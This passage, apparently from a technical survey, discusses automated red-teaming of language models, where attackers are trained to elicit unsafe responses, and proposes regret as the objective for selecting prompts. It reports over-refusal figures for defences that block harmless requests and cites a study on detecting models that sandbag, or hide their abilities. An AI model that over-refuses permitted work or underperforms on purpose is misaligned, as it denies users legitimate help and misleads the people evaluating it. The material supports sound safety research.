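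After the repair, a second round of attacks had a failure rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%. When failures are this rare, even a good judge's errors matter. Three human annotators reviewed 100 responses from the first round and agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. If 63.5 of every 100 prompts drew an unsafe verdict and 4% of those verdicts were wrong, the judge reported about 2.5 false failures per 100 prompts. If it reported as many in the second round, more than half of the 4.3 failures per 100 prompts would be false.

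### Text that no user would write

Nothing in the loss depends on whether anyone would type the prompt, which is how the gradient searches ended up with garbled text. A common correction adds the prompt's likelihood under a language model to the reward. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained an attacker to continue an ordinary Reddit conversation in a way that led the target to continue it with something unsafe. The reward was

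R = α · U(response) + ζ · U(prompt and response) + γ · log P(prompt | conversation) / n,

where U is a safety classifier's score for how unsafe the text is, P is the probability that the target itself would have written the prompt, n is the prompt's length in tokens, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The likelihood term is the negative of log perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. When log perplexity rises by 0.7, the average token becomes about half as likely.

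The main target was Llama 3.1 8B without safety training or chat training. Each attacker had three turns:

| Source of the attacks | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on known toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 4.42 | 5.7% |

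Hardy and colleagues then varied γ and found that, with less weight on likelihood, the attacker drew more unsafe responses but wrote less likely text. Yet when they grouped prompts by perplexity, the more likely ones tended to succeed more often, even for the other attackers. These findings are compatible if a few improbable strings work unusually well and an optimiser finds them. The 39% comes from a single training run. Some of the successes may also be classifier errors, because the same classifier was used to reward the attacker and count its successes.

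The correction somewhat reduces attack success, and it relies on perplexity, an imperfect measure of what users write. The human-written prompts had higher perplexity than ASTPrompter's, so a strict perplexity limit would reject many prompts that people wrote.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a likelihood term partly to guard against judge errors. They warn that if the toxicity score has too much weight, the attacker is likely to drift towards improbable text that merely fools the classifier. But they multiply the probabilities of all tokens without adjusting for length, which penalises long prompts. They give three examples of grammatical prompts with nearly perfect toxicity scores. The shortest had a log-likelihood of −26, while the longer two had −83 and −88, so they received much lower total rewards.

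### Many copies of one failure

Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE to train one attacker against Google's Gemma 2B, with no reward for variety. The attacker came to produce almost only one prompt, which worked 98% of the time. It had the highest success rate against Gemma 2B of any attacker in the comparison. When the prompt was tested on ten other models, it worked 91% of the time against Mistral 7B and never against the other nine.

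Hong and colleagues' correction, curiosity-driven red-teaming, rewards the attacker for novelty as well as toxicity. One bonus falls as a prompt shares more wording with earlier prompts, and another falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs. Both use the attacker's whole history, so a successful prompt brings a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it. A further bonus encourages randomness, but an attacker can choose at random among a few prompts without finding a new one, and on its own this bonus did not reduce overlap in wording.

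The novelty weights need tuning, because an attacker rewarded too much for novelty can neglect toxicity. When Lee and colleagues tested the method, it found no successful prompt against Gemma 2B or Llama 2 7B Chat, although Hong and colleagues had counted 196 successes against the Llama model. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, so mistakes by the earlier one may explain part of the gap.

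Their own method changes what the attacker is trying to do. Instead of looking for the single best prompt, it learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

P(x) ∝ R(x).

Suppose only three prompts have nonzero rewards, of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A maximiser writes the first every time, while a sampler that chooses prompts in proportion to their reward writes them 45%, 30% and 25% of the time.

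The training method, called a generative flow network or GFlowNet, worked poorly against targets with safety training, where successes are rare. Its success rate on Gemma 2B was only 12%. The team saved the good prompts found during training and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally. This raised the rate to 85%, and 23% to 77% of the new attacker's prompts worked on ten other models, depending on the model. Against a Llama 2 target, the extra stage took two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first.

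In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared several attackers on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity of the responses averaged 0.16 for the curiosity method and 0.57 for the GFlowNet method, with similar overlap in wording. Their own attacker, which searches for variety first and toxicity second, reached 0.65 with much less overlap.

Even a proportional sampler can spend most of its time on failures that are easy to find. *Active Attacks* addresses this by periodically fine-tuning the target to refuse the prompts found so far. Those prompts then stop earning rewards, and a new attacker starts looking elsewhere. The variety of prompts levelled off after about five rounds.

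To compare Active Attacks with the plain GFlowNet method, the team trained one target on each method's prompts, then tested each target against the other method's attacker. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks prompts. Periodically retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours, or roughly 6%.

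In the same experiments, the GFlowNet prompts looked fairly diverse by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but many concerned a single kind of harm, such as invasion of privacy. The team therefore also measured how widely the prompts were spread over a safety classifier's categories.

### Over-refusal as a side effect

Active Attacks trained target models on its attack prompts, paired only with refusals, so the examples gave no information about when to stop refusing. The trained models withstood 99.7% of the attacks in the comparison and showed no significant loss of ability on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model still answers harmless requests that look suspicious.

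An attack success rate can therefore fall while a model becomes much less useful. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. Harmful responses almost disappeared, but the share of harmless test questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

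Liang and colleagues tested ARES without its usual harmless examples, which are requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wrongful refusals on the XSTest benchmark rose from 10% to 19%, while the safety score on another benchmark improved from 97% to 99%. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the version that refused more harmless requests.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports more refusals of harmless prompts in several of its self-play settings. Its attackers learn to split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. A defender that learns to refuse such pieces will probably refuse some ordinary questions too.

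One correction is to attack with harmless prompts as well, as Self-RedTeam does. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seed prompts to rewrite, and counts the refusal of a harmless request as a success for the attacker.

DACE also rewards variety in the type of attack. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, making 120 cells, and keeps an archive of successful ones. The bonus for a prompt x is

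B(x) = max(0, ΔH(x) / ΔH_max),

where H is the entropy of the archive, which is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the grid. ΔH(x) is how much x would increase the entropy, and ΔH_max is the largest increase that any single prompt could achieve. A prompt in the emptiest cell earns a bonus of 1, and a prompt in an overcrowded cell earns 0. Unsuccessful attacks earn half the bonus. The archive also supplies old attacks for the defender to practise on, so that it doesn't forget how to resist them.

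The table shows results before and after training. The first measure covers disguised harmful prompts, the second covers harmless prompts that look harmful, and the third comes from XSTest.

| Target | Attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 6.8% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 94.0% → 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% → 7.5% | 100% → 98.8% | 93.6% → 92.0% |
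| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% → 11.8% | 99.2% → 96.0% | 90.8% → 89.4% |

The two larger models started refusing slightly more harmless prompts, but the increase was small compared with the reduction in successful attacks. Harmless seeds can't explain all of DACE's advantage, because *MAGIC* (2026), the earlier system that Yu and colleagues built on, also uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds. MAGIC's version of Qwen2.5-7B still complied with 19.8% of the disguised harmful prompts and answered 96.8% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

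DACE's attacks were more varied than MAGIC's, but by less than their coverage of the grid suggests. Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the grid and MAGIC's covered 46%. DACE rarely visited most of the additional cells, so the entropy was similar, at 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. The grid also measures only differences chosen in advance, and it describes only single-turn attacks. When an attacker could spread a request over a conversation and try ten strategies, at least one strategy succeeded for 79.1% of harmful goals, down from 94.9% before training.

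### Failures that remain

Prompts can be varied, natural and correctly judged, and still expose failures that no training would remove. After the ARES repair, many of the remaining failures involved complicated reasoning or ambiguous situations where people could disagree about whether an answer was helpful or harmful. Liang and colleagues argue that trying to eliminate these failures usually makes a model overcautious.

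DACE's scoring rules show why an attacker can keep returning to such prompts. Suppose the defender gains or loses one point for whether its response is safe and another for whether it was right to answer or refuse. The attacker asks a harmless question about a sensitive subject, and the judge labels any substantive answer "controversial", which DACE counts as harmful. If the defender refuses, it gains a point for safety and loses one for refusing a harmless request. If it answers, it loses a point for harm and gains one for answering. Either way it scores 0, compared with 2 for the right response to a clear-cut prompt.

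Apart from the bonuses for variety and correct formatting, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Once the defender handles every clear-cut prompt perfectly, the attacker gets −2 for those prompts and 0 for the borderline question. The borderline question then gives the attacker the highest reward, even though the defender can't do any better on it. A bonus for natural wording wouldn't change this, and a bonus for variety would only lead the attacker to look for other questions like it. An objective that avoids selecting such questions has to compare the defender's score with the best achievable score, as regret does.

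## Regret: scoring a prompt by the gap between achieved and achievable performance

With pass-or-fail scoring, regret is *p*\* − *p*. The general formula, which also covers partial credit and negative scores, is

regret(x) = U\*(x) − U(x),

where U(x) is the target's average score on prompt x and U\*(x) is the best average score that the reference policy could get.

DACE's borderline question has a regret of 0, because the defender already gets the best score available on it. If the defender averages 1.5 on a clear-cut prompt where 2 is possible, the regret there is 0.5. An attacker that maximises regret therefore sends the clear-cut prompt, where the defender is making a mistake it could fix.

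### Maximin and minimax regret

The idea comes from decision theory, specifically the study of choices where a person knows what each option would lead to in each possible case, but not how likely the cases are. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace two rules for such choices to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage. Wald's maximin rule, from 1950, is to choose the policy whose worst score is highest. Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

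The two rules disagree about a small example that Dennis and colleagues give, with two policies and two cases:

| Policy | Score in case 1 | Score in case 2 | Worst score | Regret in case 1 | Regret in case 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best achievable score is 100 in case 1 and 0 in case 2, and a policy's regret in each case is that score minus its own. Maximin selects A, whose worst score is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, while A's is 100.

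For a language model, policy A could be to refuse every request and policy B to attempt every request. Case 1 is then a request the model can fulfil, and case 2 is an impossible one, where trying is slightly worse than declining. An attacker that minimises the score will send case 2 to policy B every time, and training on those attacks pushes the model towards A. An attacker that maximises regret will send case 1 to policy A, which pushes the model towards B.

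Maximin is still the right rule in some cases. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends maximising the worst score when it must not fall below some threshold, as when a surgical team wants to minimise casualties. If the −1 in the table stood for a death, few people would accept it in exchange for 100 points of convenience. Minimax regret suits cases where the main concern is avoiding doing much worse than necessary.

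Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds in every case where success is possible, then any policy chosen by minimax regret does too. The proof assumes that the worst success outscores the best failure by more than the spread of scores within either group.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap between success and failure scores. A policy that succeeds in every solvable case has a regret no larger than the spread of scores within the successes or within the failures, which is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable case has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimax regret policy.

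Maximin lacks this property, as the table shows, and so does maximising the average score. In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 in each of five cases, while five other policies each score 100 in four cases and 0 in the remaining one. If the cases are equally likely, the other policies average 80, so maximising the average selects a policy that scores 0 in one case. Minimax regret selects the first policy, whose largest regret is 25 instead of 100, although its average score is five points lower.

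Pass-or-fail scoring easily meets the condition on the gap, because all successes score 1 and all failures score 0. The assumption that a single policy can succeed wherever success is possible is harder to meet. It fails when two cases look identical but need different responses.

### When loss and regret agree

If full marks are M instead of 1, the loss on a prompt is M − U(x), and the earlier relation between loss and regret becomes

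regret(x) = loss(x) − [M − U\*(x)].

If U\* is the same for every prompt, the term in brackets is a constant. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the order unchanged, so maximising loss selects the same prompts as maximising regret. This holds even if U\*, the best achievable score, is well below full marks.

When U\* varies, the comparison between two prompts x and y becomes

regret(x) − regret(y) = [loss(x) − loss(y)] − [U\*(y) − U\*(x)].

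Even if prompt x has the higher loss, regret ranks prompt y first whenever y's achievable score exceeds x's by more than the difference in loss. For example, suppose the target model scores 0.2 on x, where 0.3 is achievable, and 0.5 on y, where 0.9 is achievable. Loss is higher on x (0.8 versus 0.5), but regret is higher on y (0.4 versus 0.1).

If a refusal earns full marks, the best achievable score U\* is nearly constant across a set of plainly harmful requests, because any model can refuse. The target could have avoided every failure, so using regret instead of loss adds nothing except the work of estimating U\*. But U\* varies more if the judge also rewards helpfulness, as in Self-RedTeam's idealised game, where a bare refusal scores 0 and some requests leave more room than others for a safe and useful reply.

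Validity checks, such as those in GPT-Red's training, also make the two objectives more similar. When the software discards attacks that make the user's task impossible, the remaining prompts have a high U\*, so maximising loss on them is roughly the same as maximising regret. Without such a check, the two objectives are likely to rank three kinds of prompt differently.

Ambiguous or contradictory instructions, like those in prompt A earlier, have a low U\* and so rank high on loss and low on regret.

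For tasks beyond the target's ability, regret depends on the choice of reference policy. Suppose the target always fails a difficult programming problem and would still fail it after another month of training, while a stronger model solves it 90% of the time. The regret is 0.9 measured against the stronger model and zero measured against the retrained target. The first figure helps someone decide which model to deploy, and the second helps someone choose next month's training data.

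When a request is scored for both safety and helpfulness, U\* depends on how far the two conflict. An answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming word can get full marks for both. For a question about a dangerous chemical, the best possible answer may be cautious and partial. If the target gives that answer, its regret is zero even though it scores below full marks.

### PAIRED

Regret became a training objective for machine learning through unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some features unset, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them to create "levels" for an agent to practise on. Dennis and colleagues matched existing methods with rules from decision theory. Choosing levels at random corresponds to treating all cases as equally likely, a principle they credit to Laplace, and choosing levels that minimise the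 agent's score corresponds to maximin.

Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), approximates minimax regret with three players. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, so it corresponds to the target model. The adversary builds levels, much as an attacker writes prompts. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels and is allied with the adversary.

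A round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The software estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

A maze with no route to the goal earns the adversary nothing, because both agents fail. To earn a reward, the adversary has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If agents score more for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist will finish that one fastest. Once the protagonist has learned to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones, so the difficulty increases gradually.

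Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three players reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist are making their best joint response to the protagonist. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss. This gives a two-player zero-sum game, and the result follows from a standard theorem about such games.

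Without the condition on joint play, equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret down to zero, so the regret at equilibrium can't be positive. If some other level gave a positive regret, the adversary would have switched to it. But this guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak, since it can hold even for two agents that have learned nothing.

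Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training is unlikely to reach an equilibrium when both the agent and the level-builder are neural networks. In their alternative, the adversary only adjusts the probabilities of levels on a fixed list, with a bonus for spreading probability more evenly. They prove that this converges to an approximate local equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy slightly. In experiments that relaxed some of the proof's assumptions, the method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. The proof covers regret as an objective, but the method must still be given a regret value for each level.

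The main experiments with PAIRED used mazes on a small grid. The agent saw only a five-by-five patch of its surroundings, and the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. For comparison, the team removed the antagonist and rewarded the adversary simply for lowering the protagonist's score. They then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs:

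| Training levels | Success on "Labyrinth" | Success on "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Purely hostile adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED's agents still failed most attempts, but they did much better than agents trained with the hostile adversary. The hostile adversary's objective did not reward keeping mazes solvable, and the longest routes its agents learned to complete stayed about as short as those of agents trained on random mazes.

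In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the team raised the strength of the pushes over 300 rounds. Once the hostile adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but had to leave the antagonist able to hop.

### Regret on web pages

Mazes are far simpler than most tasks given to language models. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to agents that filled in web forms, such as login pages and flight bookings. The adversary built websites from 40 ready-made parts. Some parts, such as a surname field, added to the task, while others, such as a product carousel, were distractions.

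The original PAIRED failed to learn here. Early in training, both agents did badly and had nearly equal scores, so the adversary received almost no signal about which sites were worth building. Gur and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed roles and treated whichever agent did better on a site as the antagonist. With scores *a* and *b*, their estimate of regret was

max(*a*, *b*) − (*a* + *b*)/2 = |*a* − *b*|/2,

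or half the difference between the two agents. This estimate can't be negative, and it gives the adversary a reason to build a site whichever agent is ahead.

The regret estimate is still zero when both agents fail completely, so a difficult but solvable site looks the same as a broken one. To address this, the team added a second term to the adversary's objective, which encouraged it to use fewer parts while the better agent was scoring badly and more once that agent was scoring well. The extra term improved both the original and the flexible version of PAIRED. Agents trained with the flexible version and the extra term completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on sites they had not trained on.

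Dennis and colleagues had also tried letting whichever agent performed better serve as the antagonist, but in their mazes this worked worse than fixed roles. They suggest that the adversary and antagonist can no longer coordinate if the antagonist keeps changing. The best arrangement therefore seems to depend on the task. Fixed roles preserve the condition in the theorem, but they help little if the agents start out too evenly matched for the adversary to learn anything.

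### Regret that no training can reduce

Regret can also be high where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The agent must turn left or right at a junction but can't see where the goal is. It scores 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so an agent that chooses at random averages 0. A policy that always turns left scores 1 when the goal is on the left, and one that always turns right scores 1 when it is on the right. The random agent's regret is therefore 1 on both versions of the maze, and more training can't reduce it.

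Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the agent can see enough to find its way. Reaching the goal in these mazes scores at most 0.9, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will converge on building each of the T-shaped mazes half the time and stop building ordinary ones. The agent has then achieved minimax regret, since its largest regret can't go below 1, but it may do very badly on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

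The same problem affects the earlier coin-flip prompt, which had no regret because the reference policy also had to guess. If U\* is the best score any policy could get on that prompt alone, a policy that always replies "heads" may score 1, which raises the regret to 0.5. Whether regret filters out prompts that require guessing therefore depends on what the reference policy is allowed to know. If the reference answer was written by someone who had seen the label, or who knew what an ambiguous request meant, an unavoidable failure will look fixable.

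In one of the team's experiments, an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, scoring 1 if it did and −1 otherwise. The adversary could hide the answer, which multiplied the score by ten. When the answer is hidden, an agent that guesses averages about −9.7 out of a possible 10, a regret of 19.7. When the answer is visible, even an agent that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. An adversary that maximised regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers. The agent did no better than chance on those, and it then failed even when the answer was visible.

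The team's remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. It first finds a minimax-regret policy by the standard method. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise on the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and repeats the process on the rest. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each stage reaches equilibrium, the overall worst-case regret stays as low as possible and the worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises from one stage to the next. In the lever game, ReMiDi did as well as guessing allows when the answer was hidden and perfectly when it was visible.

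ReMiDi has to detect when a new level is indistinguishable from an old one. This is straightforward with levers but much harder with prompts, because two differently worded requests can be ambiguous in the same way. A simpler version for red-teaming might set aside prompts whose regret has stopped falling after repeated training, but it would also set aside some that the model learns slowly.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to cause stagnation, and they note that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy could do well on every level in many of those environments, and partly because the usual estimates of regret were too crude to keep selecting levels with irreducible regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation worse. Stagnation is probably a greater risk in red-teaming language models than in mazes, because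 people often send ambiguous requests.

### The scale of the scores

Multiplying the scores by ten made the hidden levers much more attractive to the adversary, although the task was the same. Prompts can also be scored on different scales. If one judge marks code out of 100 and another marks safety from 1 to 5, an attacker that maximises raw regret will favour coding prompts.

A thesis by Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, contains a possible correction. Turner was studying agents that are uncertain about their reward, not the choice of prompts, but the formula carries over. Dividing regret by U\* gives relative regret, which is unaffected when all scores are multiplied by ten but changes when a constant is added to them. Turner's proportional regret is unaffected by either:

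proportional regret = (U\* − U) / (U\* − U_min),

where U_min is the worst score that any policy could get. The result is the share of the available score that the target lost, between 0 and 1. An invented example shows how the measures behave:

| Scoring | Best | Worst | Target | Regret | Relative regret | Proportional regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
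| Multiplied by ten | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Ten points added | 18 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

Proportional regret does not reflect how severe a mistake is. If the best and worst possible responses to a prompt differ by a hundredth of a point, a target that gives the worst one has a proportional regret of 1, the same as for a catastrophic mistake. A developer who cares about severity would have to account for it separately. Calculating proportional regret requires an estimate of U_min as well as U\*.

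Rescaling regret doesn't prevent stagnation either. In the lever game, guessing gives a proportional regret of about 0.98 whether the answer is hidden or visible. The agent can't improve on this when the answer is hidden, so a policy that also guesses when the answer is visible still achieves minimax regret.

Turner proves a related limit. If the true scoring rule might be either a given rule or its exact opposite, and the agent can't find out which, every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half under one of them. Reversing the scores turns a proportional regret of *r* into 1 − *r*, and the two can't both be below one half. For a language model, this could happen if two users sent the same words but wanted opposite things.

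### Situations in which everyone does badly

Regret measures only the gap between U\* and U, so it can be high where even the best response scores poorly. A small game from Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, illustrates the point. Their subject is training an agent to work with unfamiliar partners, and the attacker's job is to generate partners that expose the agent's weaknesses. The agent chooses A or B, the partner chooses X or Y, and both receive the same score:

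| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the agent plays A. If the partner plays X, the agent scores 5 whatever it does, so the regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, the best possible score is 1 and the agent averages *q*, so the regret is 1 − *q*. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y unless *q* is exactly 1, when X and Y tie. Y also gives every possible agent a lower score than X does, so a purely hostile partner would choose it too.

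Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone searching for fixable mistakes should want Y, because X gives the agent no way to make them. But a partner who makes good results impossible may be unlike the partners the agent will meet later, who Wang, Nativi and colleagues assume will be competent.

Their first correction adds a reward for achievable performance, so that the partner maximises

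regret + λU\*,

where λ sets how much competence matters. In the matrix, X now earns 5λ and Y earns 1 − *q* + λ, so the partner switches to X once λ exceeds (1 − *q*)/4. Any λ above 0.25 is enough for every agent. However, the agent has nothing to learn from X. A strong preference for high achievable scores can therefore steer the search away from the only mistake available.

The experiments show a similar trade-off. Greater weight on competence raised the agent's scores during training, but intermediate weights gave the best results with new partners.

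A subtler problem can arise in interactions with several steps. A partner can cooperate perfectly with someone who makes exactly the expected moves and ruin the game for anyone else. Regret is then high, because an ideal player would do well from the start, which makes U\* high, while the agent's own score is low. A simulated user could do the same in a long conversation by being reasonable only if the model opens with one particular phrase.

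ROTATE, the team's full method, therefore measures both regret and achievable performance from every point the players reach, as well as from the start. The team tested this in a five-round game that either player could end early, leaving both worse off. Partners trained on regret measured only from the start were almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the possible situations, while the last partner that ROTATE produced almost never ended it.

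ROTATE's agents had the highest average scores with new partners on five of six cooperative tasks. The exception was a kitchen divided into two halves, each with nearly everything a cook needs, where training against partners that minimised the agent's score worked best. A hostile partner can do little damage there, because the agent can still achieve a good score alone. On two tasks where cooperation was essential, the same hostile training gave the worst results of any method compared. This fits the condition for loss and regret to agree, because a hostile objective does least harm when the attacker can't do much to lower the best achievable score.

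## How to estimate what the model could have achieved

A developer can measure the target's score U by running it on the prompt several times, but the best achievable score U\* is that of a reference policy that may not exist yet. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the highest possible score differs between practice levels, so nobody can know the true regret without an oracle.

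Practical methods therefore replace U\* with an estimate that is easier to obtain. If the estimate is too low, the search drops fixable failures because they look unfixable, and if it is too high, the search spends time on failures that nobody can fix.

### Checking that the task can be done

For some tasks, an ordinary program can calculate U\* exactly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They tested whether regret-based training would stop an agent from learning the wrong goal, such as running to the corner where the cheese usually is instead of to the cheese. Levels that expose this mistake were rare, in some runs only 1 in 100,000 of those generated. The team used ACCEL, a search that keeps high-regret levels and makes small edits to them, and calculated each level's best possible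 score with a graph algorithm. With these exact scores, training was robust to the mistake in all three kinds of maze, at every nonzero frequency of such levels tested.

The equivalent for a language model is a task with a checkable answer, such as a programming problem with a reference solution. The check takes little compute because it needs no further responses from any model. It also catches some broken prompts. Running a correct program through the tests for the faulty problem in *EvilGenie* would have exposed the error, because the program would have failed.

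A known solution can still make U\* too high, because it shows that a good response exists, but not that a model could find it. For example, an attacker can multiply two enormous primes and ask the target for the factors. The answer is easy to verify, but a developer learns little from the target's failure if no available model could do better. Most open-ended requests have no known solution to check a response against, though the model may still be able to do better on them. A search that accepts only prompts with known solutions will therefore discard some fixable failures.

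### Asking a second model

The developer runs a second model on the prompt a few times and uses its average score as U\*. If the second model passes, at least one model can handle the prompt. This method requires another set of responses per prompt, often from a larger and more expensive model.

The estimate is too low wherever the second model has the same weakness as the target. Gur and colleagues warn that if PAIRED's antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't train the protagonist any further.

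A second model can also reveal a real gap that isn't worth closing. When Jiang and colleagues applied PAIRED to simulated car racing, the adversary often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The antagonist scored higher on these tracks, but they gave the protagonist little useful practice.

PAIRED's formula adds a bias of its own, because it compares the antagonist's best score with the protagonist's average. If two identical agents each make four attempts at a level they pass half the time, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the antagonist's best score will be 1 with probability 15/16, or about 0.94. The estimated regret therefore averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, even though the agents are equally good. If the formula compared the two agents' average scores instead, the estimated regret would average zero.

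### Taking the best of several samples

A developer can estimate what the target could have achieved from the target's own responses. The developer collects several responses to the prompt, takes the best score as U\*, and subtracts the average score from it. If the target sometimes responds well, training might make good responses more common. This method takes little extra work because a red team often generates several responses anyway.

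This method misses abilities that rarely show. If the target passes a prompt once in 100 tries, the chance that *n* samples include at least one pass is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 7.7% for eight samples. The other 92.3% of the time, all eight fail, the best and average scores are both 0, and so is the estimated regret. If training could make the target pass every time, the true regret would be 0.99. The estimate would average only 0.077 − 0.01 = 0.067. A search over 1,000 such prompts would still notice about 77 of them, which may be enough for somebody who only needs examples, but it would probably miss any particular one.

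Noise in the judge's marks has the opposite effect. Suppose all eight responses are equally good, and the marks are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest mark will be about 1.42*s* above the true value and the mean mark will equal it, so a gap of about 1.42*s* appears where none exists. If *s* is half a point on a ten-point scale, the false gap is about 0.7 points. An attacker rewarded for large gaps will then drift towards prompts on which the judge is inconsistent.

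Taking more samples makes it easier to find a rare success but enlarges the false gap:

| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 success | Average false gap from judge noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.42*s* |
| 32 | 27.5% | 2.07*s* |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.51*s* |
| 300 | 95.1% | 2.88*s* |

One remedy is to have the judge score the winning response again and use only the new score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the false gap disappears on average. Scoring every response four times and averaging the scores would halve it. If the judge consistently overrates the same response, perhaps because it is long, neither remedy helps, and a different judge or a person has to check. Subtracting the worst score instead of the average, as the training method eva does, doubles the false gap to 2.85*s* for eight samples.

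Even a perfect judge can't separate luck from ability this way. On the earlier coin-flip prompt, eight guesses will almost certainly include a right one, so the estimated regret is about 0.5 even though the target has nothing to learn.

A search that returns to the same prompts can store the best score so far on each and use it to estimate what the model could have achieved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this estimate alongside the exact value. It worked fairly well in the two cheese mazes but badly in the third, where the agent collects keys and opens chests. The levels that would have exposed the wrong goal had few chests, and an agent was unlikely to get a high score on them by chance, so the stored best was too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on randomly drawn levels. ACCEL had succeeded in the same maze with exact scores, so the estimate seems to have caused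 the failure.

### Training the target and testing it again

The most direct way to test what the target could learn is to train it. A training run is far too expensive to repeat for every prompt, so a developer would normally train on examples of one kind of task and then score many other prompts of that kind. The training data must exclude the prompts used for scoring, or the result may only measure memorisation.

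*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a very small amount of training can improve a model's score. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), FAR.AI and Anthropic, wanted to detect models that hide their abilities. They trained each model on a single worked example of a task, written by a stronger model, and measured the change in its score. Even some models that weren't hiding their abilities improved by 10 percentage points on a test.

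It may be impossible to tell whether this sort of training reveals an ability or teaches one. For estimating regret, the difference often doesn't matter, since the higher score was achievable either way. But most of the models also jumped to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in its one example. Using that score as U\* would greatly overstate how well the model could learn to play.

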